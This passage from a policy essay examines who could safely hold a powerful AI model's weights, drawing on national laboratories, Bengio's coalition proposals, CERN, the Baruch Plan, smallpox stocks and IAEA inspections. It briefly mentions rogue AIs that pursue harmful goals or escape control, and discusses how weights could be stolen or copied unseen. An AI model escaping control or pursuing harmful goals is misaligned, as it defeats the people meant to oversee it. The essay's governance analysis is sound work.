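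Partnerships with AI companies give attackers new ways into the laboratories. Jacob Wentz argues in CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships* that classified networks can be attacked even without an internet connection, and that spies will target the laboratories' less protected partners. He notes that OpenAI has reported intrusions aimed at details of how its models work.

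Still, the laboratories should be judged against the other places that might hold a Predictor. They lost secrets to some of the world's best-funded spies, but a nonprofit in Montreal would face the same spies with a small fraction of the money and no guards of its own. A weapons laboratory is probably the safest existing place to keep the weights from an outside thief, though its security clearances do much less to stop a trusted employee from copying them onto a memory stick.

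### The guard that designs weapons

The main objection to the national laboratories is that a body whose job includes designing nuclear weapons would be responsible for making sure nobody used the Predictor to design weapons. This objection would stand even if the laboratories' security were perfect.

Scientists used Los Alamos's Venado computer in its first year for research on materials, disease and energy grids. Its move to the classified network cut off a number of those projects, Keating reports. Los Alamos said it had always planned the move, but the result was that weapons research got a computer that open science also needed. The laboratory has since planned two new machines, one for weapons and one for less sensitive science, which should ease the competition.

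Genesis has similarly mixed aims. Seven of its first 26 official challenges concern nuclear weapons and national security, according to Scientific American's *Trump’s Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons*. Some are protective, such as tracing smuggled nuclear material. Another would help weapons designers and factories work together so that new warhead versions are ready sooner. Bahrad Sokhansanj of the Institute for Law and AI, who once worked at Livermore, told the magazine that many of the remaining challenges also have military uses. A better particle accelerator, for instance, can help show how the particles inside a weapon behave.

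There is good reason to consult the laboratories' weapons scientists about which questions are dangerous. Whoever sets the guardrail's threshold must know which facts about a toxin or a metal would help someone build a weapon, and few people outside the weapons laboratories do. Los Alamos already uses Venado to study safeguards against biological threats. Defenders of the laboratories can cite this expertise as a reason to give them control, but the scientists could advise on the list of harms without holding the weights.

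### Does civilian control answer the objection?

The stronger reply is that weapons designers answer to a civilian secretary and an elected president, and Congress controls the laboratories' money, so the designers do not decide what the laboratories do. Under this arrangement, a laboratory director who secretly used the Predictor to design a new weapon would break the law and risk prison.

The Atomic Energy Commission is the best test of this reply, because Congress created it to keep atomic energy under civilian control. In October 1949 its scientific advisers, led by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, recommended against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Three of the five commissioners agreed with them. The congressional committee that oversaw the Commission pressed for the bomb, and in January 1950 President Truman ordered work on it to proceed.

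At first the Commission also had custody of the finished bombs. The armed forces asked for them in 1948 and Truman refused, but in 1951, during the Korean War, he let the air force have a few. Later presidents handed over many more, and by the early 1960s the military held most of the stockpile, which had grown from fewer than 20 weapons in 1947 to more than 20,000. The civilians lost custody through the decisions of elected presidents, not through a seizure. The presidents judged that the danger from the Soviet Union required these changes, and Congress paid for them.

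Oppenheimer's case shows how vetting can work against a custodian's independence. In 1954 the Commission took away his security clearance after hearings in which the charges included his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. The Department of Energy annulled that decision in 2022, long after his death. A scientist who objected to a ministry's questions for the Predictor would depend on the same government for the clearance needed to work at the laboratory.

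Congress can check the laboratories, as it showed when it refused the $1.2 billion and when it reorganized them against the energy secretary's wishes. It is less likely to object to weapons themselves. In the hydrogen bomb dispute it wanted to go further than the Commission did, and in 1999 senators were angry that the laboratories had let weapons secrets escape. Secrecy weakens the check further, because few members of Congress or their staff could see which questions a classified Predictor was answering.

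Civilian control therefore protects well against a rogue laboratory but poorly against a government that openly wants weapons. Someone who worries mostly about terrorists, thieves or a reckless company may be content with a weapons laboratory as custodian. Anyone who shares Bengio's view that no single government should hold superintelligence would object, because the government would control the laboratory that is supposed to restrain it.

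### Laboratories without a weapons mission

A government could try to avoid the conflict by choosing a laboratory that does no weapons work, but the laboratory might take up weapons work later, as happened in France. In October 1945 France created the Commissariat à l'énergie atomique (CEA), a state body for atomic research, with the physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie as its scientific head. The CEA's founding law mentioned national defence, but the next year France told the United Nations that its atomic research was purely peaceful. Joliot-Curie, a Communist, publicly opposed atomic weapons, and the government dismissed him in April 1950. The CEA began secret weapons work in the mid-1950s, and France tested its first bomb in February 1960. The CEA still designs France's warheads and also runs a large programme of civilian science.

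Canada, which already funds LawZero, has never built a nuclear weapon. A contractor has run its nuclear laboratories at Chalk River, Ontario, for the state since 2015, much as Triad runs Los Alamos. A Predictor there would have a guarded site with no warhead designers nearby. But a peaceful laboratory can still help arm an ally. Canada sold plutonium from Chalk River to the United States during the Cold War, some of it for the American weapons programme.

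The United States could come closer to the Canadian arrangement by putting the Predictor in an Office of Science laboratory and passing a law that bars the weapons agency from using it. A later Congress could repeal the law, but only by a public vote, whereas Los Alamos moved Venado to the classified network without needing one.

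## Could several countries hold it together?

If several countries held the Predictor under a treaty, none of them could lawfully change the rules alone, whereas Congress can change the law on an American laboratory without other countries' consent. Bengio has argued for this kind of arrangement since 2023, although he now gives governments a much larger role in it.

### Bengio's network of laboratories

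*AI and Catastrophic Risk* (Bengio, 2023) proposed a "Plan B" in case regulation failed to stop someone from building a rogue AI. A rogue AI is a powerful AI that pursues harmful goals, whether or not a person gave it those goals. Laboratories in several democracies would build AI that could defend people against such an AI. Governments would provide most of the money, but each laboratory would be a nonprofit outside government control. Their rules would forbid using AI for military or economic dominance.

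An umbrella organization would coordinate the laboratories, set their safety standards and perhaps pool their computers. Bengio wanted the member governments to negotiate the funding together, because a single government might want to use the AI against foreign rivals or its own political opponents. Together they could rule out such uses in advance. He also wanted the organization to work with a global body, perhaps linked to the United Nations, so that a few rich countries would not hold all the power.

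The laboratories would share their progress with each other but keep most of it from everyone else, since an attacker could study published defences. If they found something safe and useful, such as a medical application, they would share it with universities and companies.

This sharing is meant to remove the single point of failure. Suppose five countries each have a laboratory, and one country's new government orders its laboratory to build weapons. Nobody could resist that laboratory if it were years ahead, but if all five have shared their progress, the other four have equally strong AI to resist it with. The same reasoning applies if one laboratory builds a rogue AI by accident.

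The argument assumes that a defender with equally good AI can hold off an attacker. Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, doubt that defences will always keep pace with AI-assisted weapons. A new pathogen, for instance, might spread widely before the other four laboratories found a vaccine. More laboratories also give thieves more targets. If each of the five had, for illustration, an independent 5 percent chance of having its model weights stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft would be about 23 percent. A network therefore protects better against one government dominating the rest than against theft.

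Bengio's ban on seeking dominance is also fairly loose. He wanted the laboratories to work closely with the member countries' security agencies, and he suggested to a US advisory committee that the members might be the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The agencies would help identify threats and put defences in place, but a ministry can describe a lot of weapons research as defensive, and Bengio does not say in the 2023 essay who would decide whether it was.

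### From a backup plan to a coalition

Bengio (2025), in *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk*, described three dangers: weak actors causing chaos, strong actors concentrating power, and rogue AIs escaping control. He argued that the world should manage advanced AI as a global public good. In slides for a European Union financial-risk board that year, he said that market forces and national competition were not enough to manage it.

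Economists call something a "public good" if no one can be kept from using it and one person's use doesn't leave less for others, as with clean air. Protection from a rogue AI fits that definition well, but secret weights do not, since their holder can shut others out. Calling the Predictor a public good therefore implies that everyone should benefit from it, but doesn't settle who should control it.

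By 2026 he had a more definite answer. In the 80,000 Hours interview he called for a coalition of perhaps ten governments, bound by a treaty to develop AI safely, for everyone's benefit and without trying to dominate one another. Members could check that the others were complying, so they would not have to trust each other. Democracies would start the coalition, and it would eventually admit the whole world.

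The biggest change in Bengio's position is who makes the decisions. In 2023 he wanted the laboratories to be independent of every government. In 2026 he said companies could do some of the work, but "the decision power" should ultimately lie with governments acting together. He used to rely mostly on the laboratories' independence, and now relies on there being too many governments for one bad leader to take over.

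The purpose has also grown since the 2023 network, which was a defence in case others built something dangerous. The coalition would try to overtake the leading companies with a safer kind of AI, which would also give its members bargaining power. Bengio quoted Canadian prime minister Mark Carney's warning to middle powers that a country without a seat at the table will be "on the menu".

Wiblin objected that ten or twenty governments could join forces to oppress everyone else, one of them could seize control from the others, or their leaders could use the AI against their own citizens. A company at least has no army. Bengio answered that the treaty must state the mission clearly and the founders should be democracies, but he admitted that he could not guarantee success.

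His answer deals best with the second danger, since nine governments have good reason to stop a tenth from taking over. It is weaker on the third, because if each leader wanted to use the Predictor to watch domestic opponents, none would gain much by objecting to the others.

### One laboratory, shared computers or a treaty

In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a quite different form of joint control, a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and its member states would ban everyone else from doing so. It would be highly secure and would share the benefits among its members. They deliberately set aside the question of whether governments would ever agree to the ban.

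MAGIC would have fewer sites to steal from than Bengio's network, but if somebody seized control of it, there would be no second laboratory to counterbalance it. Bengio treats this as the risk to avoid in his 2023 essay.

People use "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, to describe several projects. The psychologist Gary Marcus used the comparison in 2017 to argue for an international research effort that would make AI a public good. In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced a €20 billion fund for very large computing centres, which the Commission likened to a CERN for AI. Scientists and companies would share the centres' machines but would not necessarily jointly own the models they trained on them.

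Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose a convention that would sort AI by risk. Countries could treat low-risk systems as they liked and would license riskier ones under common standards. Only an international joint laboratory could develop and run very high-risk systems, and nobody could build the most extreme ones until they could be made safe. A council would take the main political decisions, with a scientific commission to advise it, an agency to monitor compliance and a mechanism to settle disputes. A core group of countries could start the convention, and others could join later. A Council of Europe treaty with a similar name opened for signature in 2024, but it creates no joint laboratory and doesn't cover national defence.

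The designs differ on who would hold the weights, and most say much less about voting and leaving:

| Design | Who holds the weights | Who votes | Who can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio's 2023 network | Each laboratory holds its own and shares its progress | The umbrella body sets common rules, with no voting formula | The essay has no exit rule |
| Bengio's 2026 coalition | Open, though governments have the final say over the AI | Member governments together | Open |
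| MAGIC | The consortium alone | Member states, under rules a treaty would have to set | A state that left would also escape the ban on building its own |
| "CERN for AI" on CERN's own rules | The laboratory, which would have to publish its results | Each member state has one vote | Any member, after giving notice |
| Framework convention | The joint laboratory, for very high-risk systems | The council, on the main political questions | Depends on the treaty's final text |

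A state may be able to leave a treaty that says nothing about withdrawal. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows this with 12 months' notice if the parties meant to permit withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. In practice, a powerful state can also stop complying.

### The Baruch Plan

Governments have seriously considered putting a dangerous technology under international ownership once before. In January 1946 the UN General Assembly set up a commission to propose controls on atomic energy. The United States, the only country with atomic bombs, had to decide what to offer. Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, led the committee in charge, and David Lilienthal, who ran a large public electricity authority, led its panel of expert advisers. Oppenheimer, one of the advisers, shaped much of the panel's thinking.

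The Acheson-Lilienthal report, which the State Department released in March 1946, rejected a simple ban backed by inspectors. The plants that made fuel for peaceful reactors could also make material for bombs, so inspectors would constantly have to guess what a government intended. The report proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and thorium and would own and run the dangerous plants. Countries could do safer work under licence. An inspector who found a dangerous plant in anyone else's hands would then have proof of a violation, whatever its owner claimed to use it for.

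The Authority would also study atomic explosives, so that no government could surprise it with a new method. It would spread its plants across several countries. If one country seized the plants on its territory, the others would have plants of their own and some warning before the first bomb was ready. Bengio argues for several laboratories on much the same grounds.

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan. Baruch insisted on changes and announced them to the UN commission on 14 June 1946. He wanted swift and certain punishment for any state that made a bomb or seized the Authority's plants. He also wanted to stop the five permanent members of the Security Council from vetoing their own punishment. The United States would give up its bombs and its secrets in stages, once the controls were working. Acheson thought the punishment clause was a mistake, because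 no voting rule would let the UN punish a great power without going to war.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on 19 June by proposing the opposite sequence, starting with a treaty that banned atomic weapons and required all stocks to be destroyed within three months. He also refused to give up the veto. The Soviet government further objected that the Authority, run by a majority friendly to Washington, would own plants on Soviet soil and interfere in the Soviet economy. Baruch's sequence would have opened the Soviet Union to the Authority while the United States still had bombs, whereas Gromyko's would have made the United States destroy its bombs before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building.

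Neither country stopped its own programme while it negotiated. The United States exploded two bombs at Bikini Atoll in July, and the first Soviet reactor started up on 25 December. Baruch pressed for a decision before the end of the year, and on 30 December the commission approved a report based on his plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the commission could only make recommendations, which the Soviet Union could veto in the Security Council. The talks reached deadlock in 1948, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

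Stalin would probably have rejected the plan even without Baruch's veto clause, since he had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in 1945. The harder problem was that one side already had the weapon and the other expected to have it soon, so neither wanted to make the first concession. MAGIC would face the same problem, because the United States would have to give up its lead in AI and China would have to stop trying to catch up. According to *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), an opinion article in The Korea Times, the United States has roughly 75 percent of the world's AI computing capacity and China has 15 percent.

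### Why CERN works

CERN shows that states can own an expensive laboratory together for decades. Twelve European countries founded it under a convention that took effect in 1954, and by mid-2025 it had 25 members. They pay roughly in proportion to national income, a little over a billion Swiss francs a year in total. In *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security* (2024), Bengio suggested CERN and the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked nuclear inspectorate, as possible models. Member states created both by treaty and still control them, although Bengio called them non-governmental.

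Under its convention, CERN must have "no concern with work for military requirements" and must publish its results or make them generally available. An amendment takes effect only if every member accepts it, so a single government can block any attempt to lift the military ban.

Each member has one vote on CERN's council, however much it pays. Germany contributes about a fifth of the budget but has no more votes than the smallest member. The council settles most matters by simple majority. It needs a two-thirds majority to appoint the director-general and unanimity to admit a new member. A member can leave by giving notice. CERN kept operating after Yugoslavia left in 1961 and Spain in 1969, though Spain later returned.

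The council also cut ties with a major partner over a political crisis. CERN kept operating, but the crisis determined which scientists could use it. Russia was never a member, but it had observer status, and its scientists had worked with CERN since Soviet times. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the council suspended that status and later decided not to renew the cooperation agreement, which ended on 30 November 2024. This affected about 500 specialists with ties to Russian institutes. Some members and Ukraine criticized CERN for keeping a separate agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research, an international centre near Moscow.

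CERN's founders chose a subject with few immediate military or commercial uses, which made its ban on military work and its duty to publish much easier to accept. A working Predictor would be closer in this respect to the uranium plants of 1946 than to a particle accelerator, because it would be valuable to every defence ministry and drug company in the member states.

A joint Predictor laboratory also could not adopt the full duty to publish, because anyone who received the weights could run them without the guardrail. This secrecy would weaken the military ban, since it is hard to hide a weapons project in a laboratory that publishes its results and has visiting scientists from dozens of countries. The member countries would need some other way to find out what the laboratory is doing.

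### Delay and deadlock

Treaties take time. The American physicist Isidor Rabi proposed a European laboratory at a UNESCO meeting in June 1950, and CERN's convention took effect more than four years later. That is fast for a new international organization. CERN approved its current main accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider, in 1994 and first ran it in 2008. In 2024 Bengio thought human-level AI might be only a few years away. If a coalition took four years to write its charter, a company might already have a stronger model by then.

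A core group of countries can move faster than the whole UN. It could also start with a contract between a few governments and a laboratory, and write the treaty while the research goes on. But the laboratory's staff and funders might settle into habits before anyone has agreed on the rules.

Once the coalition exists, its voting rule strongly affects how easily it can act. Suppose ten governments vote on a proposal and each has an independent 10 percent chance of objecting. The proposal passes about 35 percent of the time if it needs unanimity, and nearly always if it needs a simple majority. Real governments influence each other, so the true figures would differ, but each additional government with a veto makes action harder.

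Deadlock is not always harmful, however. If the members cannot agree on whether to ask the Predictor about a dangerous virus, nobody asks, which is the safe result. But deadlock over whether to shut down a computer that spies have broken into would leave the spies with access. A sensible charter would therefore require near-unanimity to ask dangerous questions or loosen the guardrail, and let a few members, or even one, order a temporary shutdown. A member could abuse the shutdown power to extract concessions, so the charter would also need to set how long a shutdown can last without a wider vote.

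### Leaving out China

Bengio's original plan restricts the laboratories to democracies because he thinks authoritarian governments make worse decisions about dangerous technology and care most about staying in power. But a group of democracies might look to China like a military alliance, especially if its members were the Five Eyes. China could then respond to the coalition's progress by speeding up its own work.

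A coalition without the United States would be short of computing power. By the Korea Times' figures, all countries except the United States and China together have about 10 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, and the European Union has about half of that. Wiblin thought such a coalition would struggle to beat the leading companies at building the same kind of AI but might have a chance with a different kind, and Bengio agreed. The plan therefore depends on Scientist AI needing much less computing power than its rivals or being reliable enough that people choose it anyway, and nobody has shown either yet.

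If the United States joined, it would bring so much of the computing power that the other members would struggle to refuse it anything. Some supporters of a coalition also doubt American intentions. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reports that experts and policymakers at a closed-door meeting in Ottawa feared that the United States was not a "good-faith actor" on AI safety.

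By contrast, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The agreement would delay superintelligence until it could be developed safely, and it relies on verification because the two countries distrust each other. The paper acknowledges that the United States would give up its technological lead and that inspections could leak sensitive information. The plan is mainly for stopping a dangerous project, so the two countries would not need to share a model or agree on what to ask it.

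Cooperation on safety may be possible even if joint custody is not. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* describes a statement in which Chinese and Western scientists called for international governance of AI's gravest risks. The Korea Times notes that Washington and Beijing agreed in November 2024 that decisions about nuclear weapons should stay with humans, but that agreement did not require either side to give the other anything valuable. A coalition could share its safety methods with China early but withhold the weights until it could reliably check how each side used them. Bengio wrote in 2024 that there was no reliable way to verify an AI treaty, although controls built into AI chips might eventually provide one.

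### What a departing member takes with it

A country that leaves an AI coalition might take a complete copy of the model and lose only future updates, whereas a country leaving CERN can't take the accelerator with it.

Britain's experience with the atomic bomb shows that a country can learn enough from a joint project to build its own weapon. British scientists helped to build the first bombs at Los Alamos. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 then shut Britain out of American atomic secrets, but its scientists went home with what they had learned. One of them, William Penney, led the project that tested a British bomb in October 1952. Britain still had to spend years building reactors and making its own plutonium, whereas a country that left with the Predictor's weights would need only computers to run it.

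Members could reduce this risk by keeping the weights in one place and letting national teams send in questions. They could also encrypt stored copies and split the key so that, say, four of five members were needed to unlock them. This would protect stored copies better than a running model, which its operators might still find a way to copy. Keeping the weights in one place would also make the coalition depend heavily on the host state, a problem that Bengio's network of laboratories was meant to avoid.

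A coalition cannot fully protect against both one party seizing sole control and a member leaving with a copy. If every member has a copy, no single government can shut the others out, but any of them can leave and use its copy as it likes. If only the joint laboratory has one, a departing member takes much less, but whoever captures the laboratory controls the only copy. A compromise would be to run the same model under the same rules at two or three sites in different countries, each with staff from several member states. This would be harder to capture than one laboratory and would leave fewer copies to guard than a network of ten.

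### What governments have done in 2026

The closest thing to joint control so far is the funding that Canada and Germany have promised LawZero, a nonprofit. LawZero has announced no accompanying treaty or joint council, so for now the two countries are only funding it together.

Most of the other activity is about regulation. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, Bengio told the council on 23 September that AI companies admit their products could cause a catastrophe but have no convincing technical solution. The council's five permanent members still have the veto that Baruch wanted to limit. Nichols (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, reports that in October Bengio and fellow 2018 Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton joined 400 scientists in a letter calling for an international AI regulator. The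 signatories also want AI security breaches to be made public.

More than 30 political leaders have backed an international AI agency, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), which summarizes an article by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr. LaForge and Orr want countries such as India, Japan and Brazil to make companies pass safety tests and independent audits before selling there, which would give those countries some influence over models they do not hold. They hope middle powers will bring a common plan to an AI summit in Geneva in June 2027. They also suggest governments share testing facilities and pool money for safety research, which would give those governments some practice at running things together.

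Canada and Germany could go further without waiting for the summit by signing a short treaty that bars both from using LawZero's model for weapons, requires both to agree before anyone moves the weights, and sets out what happens if one leaves. This would be much easier for two countries to negotiate than for ten, and other governments could join later on the same terms.

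## What do smallpox stocks and nuclear material teach?

A treaty over LawZero's model would be worth little unless each government could check that the other was complying. Governments have decades of experience with such checks on the last laboratory stocks of smallpox virus and on the uranium and plutonium in civilian nuclear programmes. A custodian could copy some of these practices, but not those that depend on weighing material, because the model is a file.

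### Two collections of smallpox virus

The last person to catch smallpox naturally fell ill in Somalia in October 1977. Ten months later Janet Parker, a photographer at the University of Birmingham's medical school in England, caught it in a building that housed a smallpox laboratory, and died. Her death helped the World Health Organization (WHO) persuade laboratories to give up variola, the virus that causes smallpox. About 75 laboratories had reported holding it in the mid-1970s. WHO could not seize their stocks, so it asked governments to destroy them or send them to a designated centre. By 1984 only two collections were left, one American and one Soviet. They are now at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta and at Vector, a Russian state laboratory in Koltsovo, Siberia.

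A WHO advisory committee oversees all research on the live virus, safety and security inspections at both sites, and the supply of variola DNA to other researchers, according to *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*. Its members come from every WHO region. Scientists at either site need its scientific subcommittee's approval before they use live virus. The approved work is narrow. For 2020 to 2023, for example, WHO listed the sequencing of 40 virus samples in Atlanta and 50 at Vector.

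WHO originally meant to have both collections destroyed. Its experts recommended destroying them by the end of 1993, and in 1996 the World Health Assembly, where all member states vote, set a deadline of 30 June 1999. The Assembly then allowed a delay until 2002 at the latest, and in 2002 it dropped the deadline. In 2024 it endorsed keeping the virus, with another review due by 2029.

Supporters of keeping the smallpox virus want to use it to test drugs, vaccines and diagnostic kits in case the disease returns. The People's Health Movement, a network of health campaigners, has repeatedly called for the virus to be destroyed. There was a scientific case for each delay in destroying it, but more than 40 years after the number of collections fell to two, both still exist. Anyone who puts a custodian in temporary charge of a Predictor should decide in advance what happens if the members cannot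 agree to end the arrangement.

### What guarding two sites did not prevent

The Soviet Union was making smallpox weapons while it served as one of the two guardians. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons agency, defected to the United States in 1992 and later wrote that the military had kept about 20 tons of the virus ready for use. Nobody outside Russia has confirmed his figure, but President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that an illegal biological weapons programme had existed. In 1994 Russia moved the official collection from Moscow to Vector, a laboratory that had belonged to the programme and now became one of the world's two authorized repositories. Better inspection of the Moscow collection would not have exposed the programme, because the weapons work went on elsewhere.

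The American failure was an accident. On 1 July 2014, a government scientist clearing out a cold room at the National Institutes of Health found six vials labelled variola that apparently dated from the 1950s. The CDC found live virus in two of them. For 30 years the United States had told WHO, in good faith, that its whole stock was in Atlanta. A laboratory holding a Predictor could just as easily forget that it had a copy on a backup disk.

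A third problem is that guarding the old stocks does less good if somebody can make new virus. In January 2018 a University of Alberta team published a paper on how it had made horsepox, a relative of the smallpox virus that seems to have died out in nature, from synthetic DNA. Horsepox is not a known danger to people, and the team wanted it for a vaccine. Critics objected that the paper would help anyone who wanted to recreate smallpox. WHO's committee noted in 2021 that scientists in one country had rebuilt the COVID-19 virus from its published genetic sequence before that country reported any cases (WHO).

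The guards in Atlanta and Koltsovo remain useful because recreating smallpox would still take rare skills, and stealing a vial might be easier. But theft is no longer the only way to get the virus. A Predictor's custodian would face the same problem once another laboratory could train an equally good model.

### How nuclear inspection works

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has inspected civilian nuclear programmes since soon after its founding in 1957. Unlike the Authority in the Baruch Plan, it does not own the dangerous plants. Under the 1970 Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let the IAEA check all their nuclear material. These checks are called safeguards, and they work roughly like this:

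1. The government declares what nuclear material it has and where, along with the design of each plant. It reports later changes.
2. The plant's operator measures the material. Inspectors count items, weigh some of them and send samples to a laboratory.
3. Inspectors put seals on containers and install cameras, so that they can later tell whether anyone has moved material they have already measured.
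4. They return, sometimes at short notice, to check the seals, review the recordings and measure again.
5. They compare the books with the stock.

The last step is simple arithmetic:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg and ships 150 kg. According to its records, 550 kg should be left. If inspectors find 541 kg, 9 kg is unaccounted for. Someone may have stolen it, or the measurements may be slightly off.

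Nine kilograms would be a serious gap, because the IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as a "significant quantity", the approximate amount at which it cannot rule out that the material could be used to make a bomb. The figure for highly enriched uranium is 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and for uranium enriched below 20 percent it is 75 kg of that isotope.

The IAEA also estimates how long a well-prepared government would need to turn each material into the metal parts of a bomb: 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is already metal, 1 to 3 months if the material is in used reactor fuel, and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains that the time allowed for detecting a diversion should roughly match this conversion time. The IAEA's usual goals have been to detect a diversion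 within a month for unused plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for the same materials in used fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium. The one-month goal is too slow for material that is already metal, since converting it takes only 7 to 10 days.

Measurement error is a problem at big plants. If a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 percent, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors therefore need cameras and seals as well as the yearly balance. In 2025 the IAEA checked more than 24,000 seals and maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). IAEA inspectors spent over 14,000 days in the field and reached conclusions about 179 states (News' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026)).

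None of this would reveal a plant that a government never declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a large secret weapons programme, partly at a site they had been visiting regularly. The IAEA responded with the 1997 Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access. In countries that have accepted it, the IAEA can look for signs of hidden work nationwide. WHO has no comparable power to search for hidden smallpox.

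### When a government stops the inspections

North Korea declared in 1992 that it had once separated about 90 grams of plutonium. Inspectors took samples and concluded that it had separated plutonium more than once and probably had more than it declared. They had detected a false declaration but could not make the government correct it. After a decade of crises and partial deals, North Korea removed the IAEA's seals, expelled its inspectors and announced on 10 January 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It tested a bomb in October 2006.

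Inspectors returned to North Korea in 2007 but have had no access since 2009. The IAEA now relies largely on satellite images, and in November 2026 its director general, Rafael Grossi, said North Korea had built another extension to its Yongbyon enrichment plant since mid-September (Birchall, 2026, *UN Nuclear Watchdog Voices “Serious Concern” As North Korea Expands Uranium Enrichment*). Outsiders can still watch the programme grow because it needs large buildings.

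Inspectors were visiting Iran's nuclear sites almost daily until June 2025, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. On 12 June the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and Iran then restricted cooperation (Infobae's *El OIEA no detecta que Irán haya reconstruido sus instalaciones bombardeadas* (2026)).

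That September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on how inspections could resume. In November Grossi told the board that inspectors had visited many of the undamaged sites (IAEA, 2025). The next day Iran declared the Cairo agreement void, according to Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026). The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again in February 2026. By that autumn inspectors could work only at the Bushehr power plant.

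In a report of 13 November 2026, Grossi wrote that the IAEA could not verify the location or condition of 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent. That uranium contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities. Tabnak points out that the report does not prove Iran has diverted any of it. The IAEA has lost what it calls continuity of knowledge, the unbroken record that lets inspectors rely on earlier measurements.

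Iran says monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat of attack (Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026)). It also accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for strikes. Grossi replies that no government may suspend its safeguards obligations on its own (Arab News' *No sign Iran is rebuilding nuclear sites*). The board referred Iran to the UN Security Council on 9 September, but Russia and China voted against the referral and can veto any action there.

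Whether or not Iran's complaint is justified, a government that hosts a Predictor could also fear that an enemy would learn from inspectors' reports which building to bomb or which network to attack. A workable agreement would need to limit what inspectors may report about a site's location and defences.

### The fuel bank in Kazakhstan

Inspection is easier to accept when it brings a benefit. A country that needs enriched uranium for its nuclear power stations, and fears its supplier might cut it off, has a reason to build its own enrichment plant, which could also make material for bombs. The IAEA set up a fuel bank in Oskemen, Kazakhstan, to give countries less reason to build one. The bank has held 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium since 2019, about enough to fill one large reactor. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, gave $50 million towards it with Warren Buffett's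 backing, and governments gave about $100 million more.

Kazakhstan guards the uranium, but the IAEA owns it and decides who may buy it. A country qualifies if its normal supply has failed, it cannot buy fuel elsewhere, it has a full safeguards agreement in force, and the IAEA has found no diversion of nuclear material there. The buyer pays the market price and gets fuel but no enrichment technology.

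A Predictor's custodian could work like the fuel bank, selling answers without handing over the weights. A country that could count on fair access under published rules would have less reason to build its own model. Running the fuel bank is easier, however, because countries need it only when they can't buy fuel on the commercial market. If there were only one good Predictor, countries would want to use it every day and would argue about who went first. Customers also can't learn to enrich uranium by buying fuel, but they might save enough of a Predictor's answers to train an imitation.

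### What happens when the dangerous thing is a file?

Weights differ from the virus and from nuclear material in four ways that affect custody:

| | Smallpox virus | Uranium and plutonium | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can inspectors count it? | They can count vials, but a little virus can grow into a lot | Yes, by weight, with some error | They can list the known copies only |
| Can someone copy it unseen? | Yes, with a sample and a suitable laboratory | No | Yes, with access to the file |
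| Can someone make it afresh? | Increasingly | Yes, in large plants over months or years | Yes, with enough chips, data and skill |
| Can outsiders detect its use? | Probably, once people fall ill | Usually, if someone tests a bomb | Rarely, if the user keeps the answers private |

The first two rows show why comparing the books with the stock would not reveal that someone had copied the Predictor. A worker who takes a kilogram of plutonium leaves the plant with a kilogram less, but a worker who copies the Predictor leaves the original file in place. Inspectors could compute a short digital fingerprint of the file to confirm that nobody had altered it, but the fingerprint would be the same no matter how many times the file had been copied.

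A break in inspection would therefore be worse for weights than it has been for Iran's uranium. Inspectors do not know where the 440.9 kg is, but moving it cannot have increased the amount. If they were locked out of a Predictor laboratory for a week, they could never again be sure how many copies of the weights existed. Verified destruction would also lose most of its value, because other copies might remain.

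There would also be almost no warning time. An ordinary one-gigabit connection could send a 20-gigabyte Predictor in under three minutes. The thief would need no conversion plant and could start asking questions the same day.

### Could inspectors count computers instead?

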